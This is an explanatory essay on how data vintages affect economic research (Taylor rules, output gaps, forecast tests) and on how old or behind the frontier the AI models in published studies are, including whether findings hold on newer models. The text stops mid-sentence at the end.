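Revised data can also mislead economists about how policymakers think. Economists often infer this by estimating the numbers in Taylor's formula from actual interest rates, while allowing for the Federal Reserve to adjust the rate gradually. Using the 1994 data, Orphanides estimated that the Federal Reserve raised the rate by 1.15 points for each extra point of inflation. Using the data available at the time, he estimated only 0.10 points, which would mean that the Federal Reserve had barely reacted to inflation.

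He suggests instead that the committee was reacting to the inflation it expected. When he used the staff's year-ahead inflation forecasts, the estimated response was 1.29, and the equation fitted slightly better than the one with current inflation. In the revised data, forward-looking versions fitted worse than the ordinary rule, so a researcher who had only those data would probably have rejected the idea. The evidence is limited because it covers only 24 quarters and the committee may not have agreed with its staff's forecasts.

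Better data would not necessarily have led to different decisions. Croushore and Stark cite a 1986 study by Agustín Maravall and David Pierce, who found that revisions to the US money supply were large but that monetary policy would have been much the same with more accurate figures.

### Most of the output gap's revision comes from hindsight

The output gap is a particularly uncertain ingredient of Taylor's rule, because nobody can observe potential output. Economists estimate it by splitting the logarithm of output, q, into a trend, μ, and a gap, z:

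q = μ + z.

Only q comes from the statistical office. Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, which a journal published the following year, compared eight ways of making this split. The simplest draws a straight line through past output, while the most complex also use inflation. They applied each method to US data for 1966–1997 in three ways:

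- The real-time estimate for a quarter uses only the vintage available in that quarter.
- The final estimate uses the whole vintage of early 2000.
- The quasi-real estimate uses the 2000 vintage but leaves out everything after the quarter in question.

The quasi-real estimate makes it possible to separate the effect of revised data from the effect of knowing what happened next:

final − real-time = (quasi-real − real-time) + (final − quasi-real).

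The two estimates in the first bracket cover the same quarters, so they differ only because of data revisions. The two in the second bracket use the same vintage, so they differ only because of hindsight.

The total revisions were about as large as the output gaps themselves. For five of the eight methods, the real-time and final estimates differed more than 40% of the time on whether output was above or below potential, and for two of them the rate was close to the 50% expected by chance. The errors also tended to last for many quarters. At business-cycle peaks, all the methods underestimated the gap in real time, seven of them by more than 1.5% of output on average. The Federal Reserve staff's estimates were no better. In the 1980s and early 1990s, their typical revision was 2.84 points, while the gap had a standard deviation of 2.44.

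For most methods, data revisions were the smaller part of the problem. The larger part was that the trend is hardest to estimate at the end of a series, when nobody knows yet whether a fall in output is a recession or the start of slower growth. For example, the straight-line method initially put output in early 1975 far below potential. The final estimate of the gap for the same period was roughly zero, because growth stayed slower in later years and the line became flatter.

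Adding inflation to the models did not make the estimates more reliable, because the more complex models had more numbers to estimate. Orphanides and van Norden conclude that real-time gap estimates would remain unreliable even if statistical offices published better first figures. Economists can use old vintages to measure this problem but not to remove it.

### Forecasts that work only with revised data

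Economists can make the same mistake when they judge a forecasting method. They want to know whether it would have helped people at the time, but they test it on figures that those people did not have.

The index of leading economic indicators combines several series that tend to turn before the rest of the economy does. Earlier evaluations had fitted a forecasting equation to all the data, or to part of the data and tested it on the rest. In *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index*, Diebold and Rudebusch (1991) instead tested the index in real time, using at each date only the data a forecaster would have had then. According to McGuckin and Ozyildirim, who later returned to the question, this test showed that the index failed to predict industrial production in real time, although it did predict it in the revised historical data.

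A composite index is especially prone to this problem because its compilers can change which series it includes and how much each one counts, as well as revise the figures. If they make those choices after a recession, the revised index may seem to have signaled the recession in advance, even though the version published at the time did not.

Leading indicators may still be useful. Croushore and Stark mention later work by John Robertson and Ellis Tallman, who also found that the index predicted industrial production no better in real time than a model using only past industrial production, but that it might help predict GDP.

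In Croushore and Stark's own forecasting test, vintage had almost no effect on accuracy. They predicted average US output growth over the next four quarters from growth in the previous four, starting with the November 1965 vintage and moving forward one quarter at a time. They then repeated the test using only the August 1999 vintage. Measured against the 1999 figures, the typical error (the root mean square) was 2.38 percentage points with real-time data and 2.40 with revised data.

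The revised data gave no advantage, perhaps because such a simple model's errors are much larger than the revisions. Individual forecasts sometimes differed considerably, for example in 1976. Over separate five-year periods, the typical errors differed by about 0.2 points. Croushore and Stark suspect that other kinds of models would be more sensitive.

### Should a model learn from first releases?

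An economist who uses a single vintage can still mix figures revised to different degrees. In today's GDP table, the figures for twenty years ago have been revised many times, while the one for last quarter is a first estimate. Economists usually fit a forecasting model to the whole table, which consists mostly of heavily revised figures, and then enter the latest figure into the model.

Clements and Galvão quote Kundan Kishor and Evan Koenig, who compare revised figures to apples and new ones to oranges. The usual practice, which fits a model to revised figures and then applies it to new ones, "constructs a cider press and then feeds oranges into it".

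A simple example shows what can go wrong. Suppose next quarter's growth depends on this quarter's final value, f, with a slope of b. The first estimate, p, contains noise, so p = f + e. A model fitted to final values will find the slope b. But the forecaster has only p, and the best slope to use with p is

b × var(f) / [var(f) + var(e)].

If f has a variance of 4 and e a variance of 1, this slope is 0.8b. With b = 0.5 and a first estimate 5 points above average, the usual practice predicts growth 2.5 points above average next quarter. The best forecast is 2.0 points above average, because part of the high first estimate is probably an error. Fitting the model to first estimates would give the smaller slope without anyone having to measure the noise.

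Koenig, Sheila Dolmas and Jeremy Piger recommended this approach in *The Use and Abuse of "Real-Time" Data in Economic Forecasting* (2003). In a table of vintages, it means fitting the model to the bottom number in each column instead of to the whole last column. These figures come from many vintages, but they avoid the mistake in the investment example because they are all at the same stage, before any revision. The approach works for growth rates calculated within each vintage, but not for levels, as the 13.8% jump in GDP shows.

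Croushore and Stark (2002) write in *Is Macroeconomic Research Robust to Alternative Data Sets?* that Koenig, Dolmas and Piger assumed that revisions are news, meaning that nobody could have predicted them. This assumption helps with the figure being forecast, because the best forecast of its first release is then also the best forecast of its revised value. For the figures that go into the model, it means that the choice between first estimates and final values matters less. In the simple example, both would give the same slope.

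Another solution is to keep the revised data and correct the newest figure before using it. In the simplest model that Clements and Galvão describe, the best guess at the true value is

m + γ(p − m),

where m is the model's prediction for the quarter, p is the first estimate, and γ is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is larger when growth is hard to predict and smaller when first estimates are noisy. If the model predicted 1%, the first estimate is 3% and γ is 0.8, the best guess is 2.6%.

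Clements and Galvão report that methods that allow for revisions beat the usual practice in some cases. They advise forecasters to choose a method based on whether they want to predict an early release or the fully revised figure.

### Which published findings survived?

Vintages can change a comparison or a forecast, so they might also overturn published research. Croushore and Stark tested this by repeating well-known studies with older and newer data. Three of the tests below are in their 2002 working paper, which led to a 2003 journal article. The test of Beveridge and Nelson's work is in an earlier version of the paper, from 1999.

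| Original study | Subject | Result with other vintages |
|---|---|---|
| Kydland and Prescott (1990) | How other quantities move with output over the business cycle | Survived |
| Beveridge and Nelson (1981) | Splitting output into permanent and temporary parts | Largely survived |
| Blanchard and Quah (1989) | How output and unemployment respond to shocks | Same general pattern, very different sizes |
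| Hall (1978) | Whether past consumption predicts future consumption | Failed |

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott had reported, for example, that consumption rises and falls with output while prices tend to move the other way. The correlation between output and consumption was 0.82 in the 1990 vintage and 0.88 in the 1998 vintage. The correlation between output and prices ranged from −0.48 to −0.66 across three vintages but stayed negative. Most revisions change slow-moving trends, and Kydland and Prescott's method removes those trends before calculating the correlations.

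Robert Hall tested a theory about how households spend. If they plan ahead and already take into account everything they know about their future income, last quarter's consumption should contain all the useful information about this quarter's. He therefore estimated

cₜ = β₀ + β₁cₜ₋₁ + β₂cₜ₋₂ + β₃cₜ₋₃ + β₄cₜ₋₄ + eₜ

and tested whether β₂, β₃ and β₄ are all zero. His data gave a p-value of 0.17, which means that if the theory were true, one would see evidence at least this strong against it 17% of the time. Economists usually reject a theory only when the p-value is below 0.05, so Hall's theory passed.

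Croushore and Stark obtained the same p-value, 0.17, with the May 1977 vintage, which Hall had probably used. With the February 1998 vintage and the same quarters, the p-value was 0.02. Adding the quarters up to 1997 reduced it to less than 0.005.

This result does not quite refute Hall's theory. The p-value fell gradually from vintage to vintage but dropped below 0.05 only with the switch to chain weighting. Chain weights use prices from a whole year, so the figure for one quarter contains some information from later quarters. That could make consumption look predictable even if households behave as Hall's theory says. The older data had a similar flaw, because statisticians also use later quarters to estimate seasonal factors. Croushore and Stark conclude that it is "not at all clear" which vintage is best for this test.

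Olivier Blanchard and Danny Quah separated demand shocks, whose effect on output fades, from supply shocks, whose effect is permanent. The responses had the same general shape in all three vintages that Croushore and Stark tried. But the response to a demand shock was sometimes five times as large with 1998 data as with 1988 data, though the data had changed little. One important number in the model fell from 4.62 to 0.63.

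The problem here was probably more in the method than in the data. To estimate that number, the method needs a strong enough correlation between output growth and one of the shocks, but the correlation was only 0.04 in the 1988 vintage. Trying another vintage revealed this weakness, which had not been obvious from the original data.

Four famous papers are too few to show how often economic research depends on the vintage of its data. Croushore and Stark report that many results also held up, at least qualitatively, in other studies they examined but left out of the 2002 paper. They recommend testing new findings on old data as well as old findings on new data. A theory about consumption, for example, should not depend on whether BEA counts software as an investment.

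### When the latest vintage is the right choice

The latest vintage is usually the best place to start when finding out what happened in the economy, because it contains the most complete evidence and statisticians have calculated the whole series with one set of definitions. The economist with the investment question should have taken both growth rates from the 1999 data, or from a newer vintage if she had one.

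Which vintage to use is less obvious when one checks a forecast against what happened. Croushore and Stark point out that forecasters can hardly be expected to foresee a change in accounting methods, so one can compare their forecasts with figures from a year later, or with the last vintage before a comprehensive revision. The choice affects how accurate the same forecasts look. In the forecasting test that began with the 1965 vintage, the typical error of forecasts made with real-time data was 2.38 points against the 1999 figures, 2.67 against figures from a year later, and 2.80 against the last vintage before a comprehensive revision.

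The latest vintage is also occasionally a worse measure of the past than an earlier one. Before 1996, each change of base year distorted growth rates for years far from the new base. In 1994, an economist studying the 1970s might have gotten more accurate growth rates from a data set published in the 1980s than from the newest one.

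## How old are the AI systems in published studies, and how often is the date missing?

Croushore and Stark could work out which vintage Robert Hall had probably used in 1978, because they had old figures to compare with his. Readers of an AI study usually can't do this, so they depend on what the researchers wrote down.

Several groups have reviewed large numbers of AI studies to check how old the tested models were and whether the papers included the test date and exact model version. In three of these reviews, the newest model in a typical paper was between nine and sixteen months old when the paper appeared. In two others, between half and four fifths of papers omitted the test date.

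### Model age in days

Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications from January 2023 to November 2026 that compared language models with each other, with people or with some other standard. Most were journal articles. The newest model tested in each publication had a median age of 474 days, or 15.6 months.

| Year | Publications | Median model age (days) | 90th percentile (days) | Published after a successor came out |
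|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 190 | 246 | 365 | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 497 | 482 | 654 | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 426 | 557 | 996 | 91.9% |
| 2026 (to 28 November) | 732 | 531 | 1,295 | 97.0% |

(The percentages leave out a few publications whose model had no identifiable successor.)

The median age fell slightly in 2026, but the share of publications that appeared after a successor model was released still rose. Age in days and model generations are different measures, and Iacono points out that two models can both be 200 days old but very different numbers of releases behind. The 97% figure does not mean that nearly all the findings of 2026 were out of date.

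The median for 2023 is low partly because ChatGPT only came out on 30 November 2022, so a study of it published in 2023 could not be about a very old model. Gabashvili also changed how she found papers. Almost all of those from 2023 and 2024 came from four existing reviews, while almost all of those from 2026 came from her own searches. Among the papers from her own searches, the median was 537 days in 2025 and 523 in 2026, so the change in search method does not fully explain the small decline between those two years.

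Gabashvili's figures are close to those from an analysis of medical papers that Kim, Landman and Sundaram published in the *Journal of Endourology* in 2026. According to Gabashvili, they looked at 5,343 papers and found a median model age of 14.2 months, with a newer release already available for 94% of the papers. When she restricted her sample to 1,426 health-related publications, she also got a median of 14.2 months. The two samples may share some papers, so her result is not fully independent confirmation.

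Iacono found a lower median age, 281 days, in a much smaller audit of 40 papers and reports from July 2025 to July 2026. He chose them to cover many kinds of task and publication, so the median is weak evidence about research in general. The details are still useful because he published his coding of every paper. In 35 of the 40, at least one of the tested models already had a successor. Only three papers had clearly rerun some of their tests on a successor before publication.

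His sample also shows that a recent publication date is weak evidence of a recent model. The median model age was 395 days for journal articles and 56 days for preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review. But in three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest models tested were 455 to 722 days old.

### How much of the delay is peer review?

Slow publication explains only part of the age of models in journal articles. Gabashvili found 545 articles that gave the date the journal received the manuscript, and the median model was already 299 days old on that date. The journals then took a median of 137 days to publish.

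By her counts, 494 of the 538 articles whose model had a known successor (92%) appeared after that successor came out. For 398 of those 494 (80.6%), the successor was already out when the journal received the article. If journals had published every article on the day they received it, the share appearing after a successor would have dropped from 92% to 74%.

The date of receipt only shows when the manuscript reached the journal that published it. If other journals had rejected it first, the months it spent with them count as time before submission, so some of the 299 days may be peer review. The rest could be time the researchers spent choosing a model, getting approval, running the test or writing. A test date would separate the time before the test from the time after it, but Gabashvili generally did not have one.

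Preprints give some further evidence that journals are not solely responsible for the models' age. The median model was 218 days old when researchers posted a preprint, compared with 299 days at journal submission. Gabashvili put the difference at 109 days after adjusting for the year and for how she had found the papers. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a fuller analysis that also adjusted for the field and the model tested, so it may depend more on who writes preprints and what they study than on the format.

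Peer review delays may matter more as releases speed up. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra after 75 days, while a typical journal in this sample took 137 days. At that pace, even a paper submitted on the model's release day would have been published after the model was replaced.

Randomised trials, which assign people by chance to use an AI system or not, are the slowest kind of study and the kind doctors trust most. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, searched the titles and abstracts of 11,628 records in PubMed, a database of medical research, for the names of models. The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before the trial was published, while the median preprint tested one released three months before.

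Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the people who run trials choose old models and could choose newer ones. They argue that the slowness of trials is not the main reason the models are old. Of the trials that named a model, 62% tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families that developers were still updating, trials and preprints did not differ.

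Their method can't really support this conclusion. When an abstract mentions GPT-4, they assume the researchers used the most recent GPT-4 release available on the day of publication. A trial that tested GPT-4 in 2023 and was published two years later would therefore get the same lag as a preprint that tested the latest GPT-4 a week before it appeared. The comparison could hardly have detected slow trials, and it included only 22 trials anyway. A trial that began with GPT-3.5 when that model was new would also count as a study of a discontinued family, even if the choice was sensible at the time.

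### Distance in capability

Model age does not capture differences in capability between models released on the same day. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet on the same day, but Opus was more capable. A study that tested only Sonnet was further behind the frontier than Sonnet's release date suggests.

Gringras and Salahshoor therefore measured distance in capability, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The research group Epoch AI calculates the ECI from many benchmarks in coding, mathematics, general knowledge, writing and agentic tasks (tasks a model carries out in many steps). The version they used covers about 165 models.

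A simple average of scores wouldn't work, because different models have taken different benchmarks and some benchmarks are harder than others. Epoch instead uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests at the same time. In a typical formula of this kind, a model with capability C has an expected score of

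1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark with difficulty D. The number a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Take an invented benchmark with D = 140 and a = 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 would score 50% on it, and one with a capability of 150 would score 73%. A computer searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores together. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared if other models link their benchmarks.

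Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged, so the scale has no natural starting point and only differences between values on it are meaningful. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The index doesn't directly measure medical, legal or teaching ability, and Epoch warns that a specialised model can score low despite being very good in its own field. The index also uses each model's best result on a benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort, whereas a study may have run the same model with its reasoning turned off.

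Still, the ranking doesn't seem to depend much on Epoch's choices. For 53 models, Gringras and Salahshoor found a correlation of 0.93 between the ECI and ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

They define a paper's gap as

gap = ECI of the best model publicly available on the test date − ECI of the best model in the paper.

The researchers searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, for terms such as "LLM" and "ChatGPT" in papers from January 2022 to April 2026, and got 112,303 results. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then read the titles and abstracts and picked out the 18,574 papers that had tested a named model on a practical task. They could calculate a gap for 12,668 of these.

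The median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median gap represents roughly ten months of progress. The median ranged from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education. About one paper in six tested the frontier model.

The gap between the frontier and the models tested in papers grew by 4.07 points per year of publication. If the frontier rose by 12.5 points a year, the tested models improved by about 8. The median gap fell from 12.63 points in 2023 to 2.21 in 2024, then rose to 14.01 from 2025 on. By 2024 the most commonly tested model was GPT-4, which was probably still close to the frontier when researchers ran many of those tests.

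Some of these findings depend on choices about the data. DeepSeek's readings sometimes differed from those of human coders, and the two human coders agreed less often than planned on which model was a paper's main one. The researchers' plan required them to stop and revise the coding if this happened, but they continued without first doing so. They later adopted a mechanical rule that selects the model with the highest ECI score. Selecting the listed model that was furthest behind would have raised the median gap to 14.01.

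### How missing dates weaken the audit itself

A model's age can be calculated from public dates alone, but the capability gap also requires the test date. Gringras and Salahshoor could search the full text of 4,757 papers for a test date, and found one in only 877. For almost all the other papers, they assumed the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later.

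The assumed delay between testing and publication has a large effect on the measured gap between the tested model and the best one available. Suppose a paper appears in December without a test date, and a much stronger model came out in August. The researchers could have used the stronger model if they ran the test in October, but not if they ran it in June. A longer assumed delay means an earlier test date, when the best available model was weaker, so the gap is smaller.

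| Assumed delay between test and publication | Median gap (points) | Growth of the gap (points per year) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days (main analysis) | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

The gap is positive and growing in every row, so it seems safe to conclude that typical studies test models behind the frontier. The size of the gap is much less certain, because the largest estimate is almost four times the smallest.

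The 746 papers that stated a test date and had the other information needed require no assumption about the test date. Their median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the main estimate and close to the bottom row of the table. One explanation is that the real delay is usually nearer to a year than to six months, in which case the main estimate is much too high.

Another possible explanation is that papers with test dates aren't representative, because researchers who record the date may also take more care to use a recent model. The papers with available full text also came more often from 2023 and 2024, and the median gap in 2024 was small. We can't tell from the data which explanation matters more. But the 10.45 figure, which appears first in the paper's abstract, rests mostly on assumed dates, so it is probably best read as an estimate somewhat above the middle of the plausible range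 rather than as a measurement.

Missing version names cause a similar problem. In 1,897 of the 12,668 papers, the main model was simply "ChatGPT". Gringras and Salahshoor counted all of these as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023, even if the paper appeared in 2026. They also tried other treatments:

| What "ChatGPT" without a version is taken to mean | Median gap (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo of June 2023 (main analysis) | 10.45 |
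| A model chosen by test date, such as GPT-4o from May 2024 | 9.01 |
| Leave out every paper that mentions it | 7.49 |
| The best OpenAI model available in ChatGPT on the test date | 2.21 |

They then checked 189 papers that said only "ChatGPT" in the abstract but named a particular model in the full text. The main analysis had overstated the gap in 119 of them and understated it in none. Correcting these gaps left the overall median at 10.45, but they could not check most papers of this kind.

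Among 75 papers with tests after GPT-4o came out, 46 had used an older model, so it would also be wrong to assume that everyone used a newer one. The median of 2.21 is therefore probably too low, since few researchers would always have had the best model in the product.

### Dates and versions in the papers

Overall, 18.4% of papers gave a test date, but the share was 28% in medicine and 5% in coding. Gringras and Salahshoor found no sign that the share was rising from year to year.

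Studies in leading medical journals reported the test date more often. *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Ko, Heo and colleagues, 2025) examined 159 studies from November 2022 to June 2024 and found a test date in 81 of them (50.9%). It included only journals in the top tenth of their specialty, ranked by how often other papers cite them. Two reviewers separately read each study and its supplementary files, and a third person helped settle disagreements.

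Better journals may require more detail, which would explain much of the difference between 28% and 50.9%. The method may also explain some of it, because Ko and colleagues checked supplementary files as well, and human readers may notice dates that a language model misses. Still, about half of the studies in the best medical journals gave no test date. At least 55 of the 159 had used a public interface such as ChatGPT, where a missing date matters most.

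The figures for versions differ even more, but the studies counted different things. Ko and colleagues found a version in 96.9% of studies, Bin Tareaf and colleagues in 67.8% of the records that named a model, and Iacono found a precise identifier in 7 of 40 (17.5%). A name such as GPT-4 is a version, but it covers several snapshots, and Iacono accepted only a dated snapshot or something equally exact. Bin Tareaf and colleagues accepted much weaker evidence, including an access date or a technical setting, but searched only titles and abstracts. Among the types of original study in their sample, randomised trials had the lowest rate, at 50%.

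Researchers sometimes report an imprecise model name because the developer provides no dated version. The audit *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) tested the mental health advice of 41 models from eight developers, and only five of the models were available as dated snapshots. For the other 36, the researchers recorded the run dates and the model name that the developer's system returned with each answer. Some of the undated names may still refer to fixed builds, as Anthropic's newer ones do.

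### Conclusions about "AI"

A missing date does less harm if the abstract at least names the model. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%) state their conclusions about AI or language models in general. DeepSeek marked only about 42%, but it missed about a quarter of such conclusions when checked against 231 papers labelled by people, and the estimate corrects for this. Using only one coder's labels changes the estimate to 50.2%, and using only the other's changes it to 58.6%.

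The odds that an abstract generalizes in this way rose by about 23% a year. Some of these generalizations may be justified, and the estimate does not separate them from the rest. A study that tested ten leading models, for example, has better grounds for writing about "language models" than a study of one small model.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not find that papers reporting AI failures had tested especially old or weak models, though they had expected to. After adjustment for field, year and journal, the gap was 0.29 points smaller for papers with negative conclusions than for those with positive ones. The confidence interval ran from 0.79 points smaller to 0.20 points larger, so the difference could easily be zero.

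Papers with negative conclusions had a gap about 0.9 points larger in journals but about 1.7 points smaller in preprints. With so many subgroups, a few such differences could arise by chance. The test also compares different papers, so it can't show whether a negative finding would change if someone repeated the study with a newer model.

### Why the estimates differ

| Audit | Publications with a usable figure | Which model counts | Result |
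|---|---|---|---|
| Gabashvili | 1,845, mostly journal articles | Newest tested | Median age 15.6 months |
| Kim and colleagues | 5,343 medical papers | Newest tested | Median age 14.2 months |
| Iacono | 40, chosen for variety | Newest tested | Median age 9.2 months |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 5,775 medical records | Latest release of the newest family named | Mean age 4 months in early 2023, 18 months in mid-2026 |
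| Gringras and Salahshoor | 12,668 from several fields | Most capable tested | Median 10.45 points behind on the test date |

The mix of publications explains part of the difference. Preprints usually test newer models, and they make up 35% of Iacono's sample but 8% of Gabashvili's. The audits also leave out papers that do not identify a model well enough. Gabashvili set aside 246 records with no reported version, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues could calculate an age for only half of their records. Nobody knows whether the models in the excluded papers were older or newer.

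The median age in Gabashvili's audit stopped rising in 2026, while the mean age in Bin Tareaf and colleagues' audit kept rising. Both can be right, because very old models can raise the mean without raising the median. In Gabashvili's data, the 90th percentile of model age rose from 996 days in 2025 to 1,295 in 2026.

Unversioned names may exaggerate the rise in the mean age of the models studied. Bin Tareaf and colleagues put "ChatGPT" in the same family as GPT-3.5, so an abstract from 2026 that names only ChatGPT counts as a study of a model more than two years old, regardless of which model ChatGPT was running by then. When they included only families with a release since the start of 2024, the mean age rose by 0.24 quarters per quarter instead of 0.33.

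Some of the rise would also happen without any change in researchers' behaviour, since a model that is no longer updated keeps getting older. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated that if researchers had kept the mix of model families they used in 2023, the mean age would have reached 10.9 quarters by mid-2026, instead of the actual 6.1. Researchers' switch to newer models offset only about 56% of the ageing.

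## Do conclusions change when a study is repeated on a newer system?

A study of an old model misleads people only if a newer model would have given a different answer. Readers can't tell this from the model's age, and researchers rarely check. Only three of the 40 papers in Iacono's sample clearly did.

Results vary where researchers have repeated a test. AI forecasters matched a team of professionals in 2026, after seeming to make no progress over four earlier contests. Newer models did no better than older ones on a test of judging research proposals.

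### Forecasters against bots

The forecasting platform Metaculus has run much the same contest since 2024. Each season it asks AI bots and ten professional forecasters to estimate the probabilities of future events, such as OpenAI filing to sell shares by a certain date. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus picks the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions, combines their forecasts, and compares the result with the professionals' combined forecast. A score of zero means the two groups were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate.

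| Season | Bot team's score | Professionals ahead by more than chance could explain? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

The last score, exactly −0.26, comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. In mid-2025 a careful reader of these results could have concluded that professionals were better than bots and that bots weren't catching up. The first conclusion was right at the time. The second was reasonable, but the next comparison, less than a year later, contradicted it.

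Equal team scores do not prove that the two sides are equally good. The confidence interval for spring 2026 ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals could really have been almost five points better. They also did better as individuals, taking nine of the top ten places on a joint leaderboard that spring and six, including the top four, in summer.

Newer models may be only part of the reason the bots improved. Metaculus enters bots of its own that all use the same prompt and differ mainly in the model. In spring 2026, its GPT-5.1 bot averaged 11.3 points against the others, while the bot running the successor model, GPT-5.2, averaged 8.6. A bot running o3, an OpenAI model from the previous year, averaged 8.5. The confidence intervals overlap, so this isn't evidence that GPT-5.2 was worse, but a researcher who replaced GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2 would have seen no gain.

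These simple bots came first and second in the two contests of early 2025, but none of them reached the top ten in spring 2026. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several kinds of research in parallel and combined the results of multiple runs. Much of the progress may therefore have come from the software around the models.

Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, went back to his own claim of a year earlier that no language model was a match for top human forecasters when the question was about politics or society. He thought it had probably been true when he wrote it and no longer was. (He works with a company that makes forecasting bots.)

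In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result against superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. Good Judgment, a firm that offers human forecasts to decision-makers, objected in *Not So Fast* that some of the questions could be answered from sports or climate records, and that the leading systems might be copying prices from prediction markets.

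### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers between February and June 2025. The programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. According to the abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, AI made them take 19% longer. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved 20%.

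METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025, with more programmers and newer tools. It was meant to show how the effect had changed, but in February 2026 METR announced that the data were unreliable. A growing number of programmers had declined to take part because they didn't want to do any of their work without AI.

Refusals like these probably make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose AI saves half of all programmers 40% of their time and the other half nothing. The true average saving is 20%. If everyone in the first half refuses to take part, the trial will measure an average saving of zero.

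Some people nevertheless reported that the follow-up had found an 18% productivity gain. The blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrected them, explaining that METR could not complete the experiment as planned and did not consider the data good enough to support that result.

METR thinks AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. It bases this belief mainly on what participants said in conversation, which is a weak basis because participants in the first trial had misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by almost 40 percentage points. The slowdown of 2025 may well have disappeared, but we can't tell from the second experiment how AI affected programmers' speed in early 2026.

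### Was it the model or the set-up?

The METR experiments also differed in their participants and tools, so even with good data, researchers could not have isolated the effect of newer models. Isolating that effect is easier with benchmarks, because researchers can keep the tasks the same.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar games by playing them without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark, the best of the leading systems, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter made for OpenAI's models (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). The adapter lets the model keep its earlier reasoning from one step to the next.

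Let S(m, c) be the score of model m in configuration c, with 1 for the older model and the standard software, and 2 for the newer model and the adapter. The total change then has two parts:

S(m₂, c₂) − S(m₁, c₁) = [S(m₂, c₂) − S(m₂, c₁)] + [S(m₂, c₁) − S(m₁, c₁)].

If the standard software was the same at both dates, this gives

99.9 − 0.5 = 37.2 + 62.2.

The newer model accounts for 62.2 points and the adapter for the other 37.2, though the split might be different if Opus 4.6 had also been tested with a similar adapter. The conclusion that AI could not learn these games was out of date within months, with or without the adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that the model needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

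Iacono lists comparisons between old and new models. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 scored 11 points higher than GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software, GPT-4o scored 33.2% and GPT-5 scored 74.9%. He warns that prompts, tools and testing software also differed in these comparisons, so the gains don't measure the effect of the model alone.

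Even a real gain of 11 points may not change a study's conclusion. If the pass mark of an exam is 60%, a system that rises from 55% to 66% goes from failing to passing, but one that rises from 68% to 79% passes both times.

A model's general capability also doesn't let us predict whether a study's conclusion will hold for a newer model. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. The two models in the title had roughly the same value on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on these tasks. None of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. A conclusion based on a model ten points behind the frontier on the index could therefore still hold, while a conclusion based on a frontier model could fail for another model with a similar index value.

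Progress can also be uneven within one field. Ai2 (2026), a research institute, reran its benchmark of scientific work on newer models. It found that GPT-5.5 did better at writing code and analysing data, but that success at these separate steps did not reliably lead to success on a whole research project.

### A test on which newer models did no better

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and could then change their scores. In the final test, a model sees 92 pairs of proposals and has to pick the one the researchers preferred in each. The scores in each pair differ by at least two points, and the researchers felt confident about them.

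Guessing would score 50%, and human researchers would score an estimated 77%. The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to 50%, although they were among the leading models on general tests of agentic work.

This looks like a decline, but 92 pairs are too few to show one. The standard error of a guessing model's score is

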